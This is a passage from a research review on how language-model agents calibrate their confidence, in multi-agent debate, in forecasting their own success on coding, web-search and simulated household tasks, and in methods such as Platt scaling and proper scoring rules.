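Debate narrowed the gap in all six comparisons, so confidence became an even poorer guide to who was right. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to copies adopting popular answers, which they say inflates everyone's confidence. But average confidence after debate was within two points of its level in solo work, and in one case it was lower. The evidence that debate weakens the link between confidence and correctness is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it inflates confidence further.

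Agreement did grow on the multiple-choice questions. After debating, an average of 90 percent of Qwen 2.5's copies gave the most popular answer, compared with 82 percent after reconsidering alone. But the teams that debated were right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent for teams whose members reconsidered alone. A group can thus look surer of a wrong answer because more of its members give it, even if none of them reports higher confidence.

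Larger models can have the same problem. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Their second-round confidence followed their first-round confidence far more closely than it followed correctness. This doesn't show whether confidence rose, because the pattern would be the same if every agent had added ten points in the second round.

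The small change in confidence was also reasonable, because a typical second-round argument was very close in meaning to something in the first round. The main fault was that first-round confidence was a poor predictor of who was right.

Multi-agent debate usually has no assigned sides, but this study partly departed from that by giving each copy a role. A skeptic looked for contradictions and missing support, an advocate accepted evidence that supported the claim even if it was worded differently, and a domain expert checked the details. All three could reach either verdict, but the panel still tended toward "unsupported" when the skeptic spoke first and toward "supported" when the advocate did, so even a mild role can influence a group's answer.

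### Attempts at repair

If uneven inflation distorts the comparison between agents' confidence scores, correcting each agent's scores should help. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, paired GPT-4o mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. The models exchanged answers, reasons and confidence scores, and if they still disagreed at the end, the more confident model's answer became the final answer. The scores came either from the number each model stated or from its token probabilities.

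The most reliable correction was Platt scaling, which uses practice questions to estimate how often a model is right at each level of raw confidence. In all 16 comparisons, pairs that exchanged scores corrected this way were 1 to 5 points more accurate than pairs that exchanged no scores. Part of the gain probably came from how the pairs settled disagreements, since those without scores chose an answer at random. But the individual models' final answers improved too, with Llama's accuracy rising from 69 to 75 percent on one set of reasoning problems.

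Removing the correction changed accuracy by no more than 1.5 points in ten of the 16 comparisons and lowered it by 2 to 5 points in the other six. One of the larger drops occurred when GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 answered general-knowledge questions using token probabilities. Their accuracy fell from 83.5 to 80.1 percent, slightly below the 80.5 percent they achieved without exchanging confidence.

Lin and Hooi traced this drop to misleading confidence scores. They looked at cases from the first round after the initial answers in which only one model was right and the two scores differed. Without the correction, the correct model was more confident in only 27 of 99 cases, so picking the less confident model would have worked better. With the correction, the correct model was more confident in 100 of 174. This fits the voting example, in which confidence does harm when the agents that are wrong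 have more of it.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to correct the confidence at its source. They trained two small models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to take other agents' confidence into account. If we write the stated confidence *w* as a fraction, the reward for it was proportional to log *w* when the answer was right and log(1 − *w*) when it was wrong. For a model with a true chance *p* of being right, the average is

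*p* log *w* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *w*),

which is highest when *w* equals *p*, so this is a proper scoring rule. The models also received a reward for correct answers.

Zhu and colleagues use the martingale property differently in their theoretical argument, treating it as a limitation of debate. Choi and colleagues had earlier modeled a debate between identical agents and shown that, on average, discussion doesn't change the probability an agent gives to the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues prove that this probability rises on average if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more often correct.

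The second condition is hard to meet. In the teams that Bertalanič and Fortuna studied, the initial correlation between confidence and correctness ranged from 0.02 to 0.17, so untrained agents would gain little from weighting each other's answers this way.

After training, groups of five copies were more accurate than untrained groups on all six sets of questions, for both models. The trained groups also did better than a simple majority vote without discussion, which takes less computation, in 11 of 12 cases. Eight of those gains were 2 points or less, and the largest was 6. These comparisons measure accuracy, so they don't show how well the trained agents' confidence matched their results.

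To separate the effect of confidence from that of practice, Zhu and colleagues trained other copies only to pick the best answer from a group. When both kinds of group started from deliberately varied answers, training with confidence gave better results in 11 of 12 cases, though usually by only about a point. Confidence seems to help, but much of the gain over ordinary debate has other causes.

### Agents that forecast their own success

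In one respect, solo work is closer than group deliberation to the assigned-side debates. An agent can change its approach, but it keeps forecasting the same event, that it will complete the task. The martingale property therefore applies to its forecasts as it does to win estimates, so they should not rise on average.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks that required changes to existing software. Other copies of each model estimated its chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after reading the finished code. They could inspect the files but not run tests.

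| When the copy made its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| Halfway | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| After reading the finished code | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| After reading it to look for bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |
| Actual success rate | 35 | 22 | 27 |

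The estimates for finished code were 34 to 55 points too high, compared with 23 points for the debaters' opening bets against different models. These reviewers had no assigned side and were judging code written by another copy of the model, so severe overconfidence can occur without a side to defend or ownership bias.

Favoritism toward their own model doesn't explain it either. GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's code higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. Both ratings fit the simpler explanation that GPT's code was better, since GPT succeeded more often.

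Confidence fell while the work was in progress. Most forecasts moved closer to the truth, although Claude's ended up too low. But they fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop was almost useless for spotting failures. The estimates then jumped when copies of the models saw finished code, in Claude's case from 17 to 61. We can't attribute the whole jump to the code, because the prompts also differed, and those used during the work included questions about signs of confusion.

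A polished result can still raise a model's confidence. On one task, a copy that had seen only the assignment estimated a 45 percent chance of success because it doubted that the agent would know the exact names of certain browser settings. Another copy estimated 82 percent after reading the agent's code, which looked plausible but failed.

#### Looking for bugs

Of the methods used before or after the work, asking a copy of the model to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success gave the best calibration. When the code had failed, 72 percent of ordinary reviews put the chance of success at 70 percent or more, compared with 45 percent of bug-hunting reviews. A bug-hunting review cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

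A prompt like this may only make a model more pessimistic about everything. This happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points for working code and 12 for broken code. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for working code and 18 for broken code, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16, which suggests that looking for bugs helped these two models recognize broken code. With only 100 tasks, though, the differences for Gemini and Claude could be due to chance. A prompt to consider why the opponent could win slowed the rise in debaters' confidence, but we don't know whether it helped them recognize debates they were losing.

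For GPT, adjusting the ordinary estimates with Platt scaling gave much better calibration than looking for bugs. But the original estimates contained little information about which tasks would succeed, so the adjusted ones must mostly have been close to GPT's overall success rate of 35 percent. A forecaster can be well calibrated this way without being able to tell one task from another, like the debaters that always bet 50.

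#### Searching the web

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models answer difficult questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. Confidence separated successes from failures only at the end. Average confidence was 77 percent halfway through, although only 31 percent of the attempts succeeded. By the last step it had fallen to 65 percent, still 34 points above the success rate.

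Compared with its average over the first 70 percent of an attempt, final confidence was 15 points higher when the answer was right and 6 points lower when it was wrong. A forecaster that learns from evidence should behave like this. In randomly chosen pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, final confidence was higher for the successful one about 85 percent of the time. For confidence halfway through an attempt, the figure was at most 60 percent, little better than chance.

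Li and colleagues suggest that early confidence is uninformative because agents often abandon a line of search. For one question, an agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 percent during searches that it later gave up, then rose to 95 percent once it had found the right person. Consistent with this, restarting the task when final confidence was low worked better than interrupting an attempt when confidence dipped.

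#### Household tasks

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from late 2026, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks, such as finding and eating bread, in simulated rooms. The simulation sometimes interfered, for instance by making the agent drop an object. Before, during and after each task, the agent listed the requirements it expected to have met by the end and gave its confidence that the list was exactly right.

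At first the agents expected to complete nearly everything. Their forecasts then fell toward the actual results but were still too optimistic at the end. Confidence in the lists and the lists' accuracy were both higher after the task than before it. The rise in confidence is again partly justified, because the agents could change their predictions.

The agents overestimated their current progress more as the tasks went on, by 11 to 22 points in the late stages. This is the closest parallel to confidence escalation in these solo studies, but Yang and colleagues suggest that progress may simply have become harder to check. An agent that has done nothing is usually right to report no progress, but later it has to verify each finished step and notice if an earlier one has been undone.

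Mistakes about progress also affected the forecasts. In one case, an agent dropped its bread, saw that its hand was empty and concluded with 88 percent confidence that it had made progress, even though the bread was visible on the floor. After false reports of progress, agents that left their forecast unchanged gained confidence in it, though less than after real progress. Agents that revised their forecast while falsely reporting progress raised the share of the task they expected to complete by an average of 31 points, and the forecasts became less accurate.

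Debaters might make a similar mistake if they count every rebuttal they write as progress toward winning. The household agents, however, also received feedback that lowered their confidence, such as an error message after a failed action.

### What sets the assigned-side debates apart

Models can be overconfident whether or not they have a side to defend, but in these studies a broad rise in confidence that the evidence doesn't justify appears mainly when they do. None of the studies isolates the effect of having a side. The nearest comparison comes from Lin and Hooi, who also tested an existing method in which one model had to oppose the other's answer. This method was less accurate than ordinary discussion in seven of eight comparisons, partly because the opposing model gave wrong answers to questions it could otherwise have answered correctly. Forced opposition can therefore reduce accuracy,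 but these results don't show how it affects confidence.

A model working alone can also get feedback from the world, such as a web page that contradicts its guess or a door that is still closed. A debater receives only its opponent's speeches and can't see how the judge is reacting. But feedback doesn't guarantee good updating. The programming forecasts fell whether the model succeeded or failed, and the chatbots in the Carnegie Mellon study tended to become more overconfident after finishing a task.

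Agents in groups can respond to a strong objection by changing their answer, and agents working alone can try another approach. A debater assigned a weak position can stay calibrated only by reporting a low chance of winning, which most debaters rarely did.

We can't tell which of these differences matters most, because the studies also used different models, tasks and wordings. The models in the household tasks were more than a year newer than Prasad and Nguyen's debaters, so some of the contrast may come from progress in the models.
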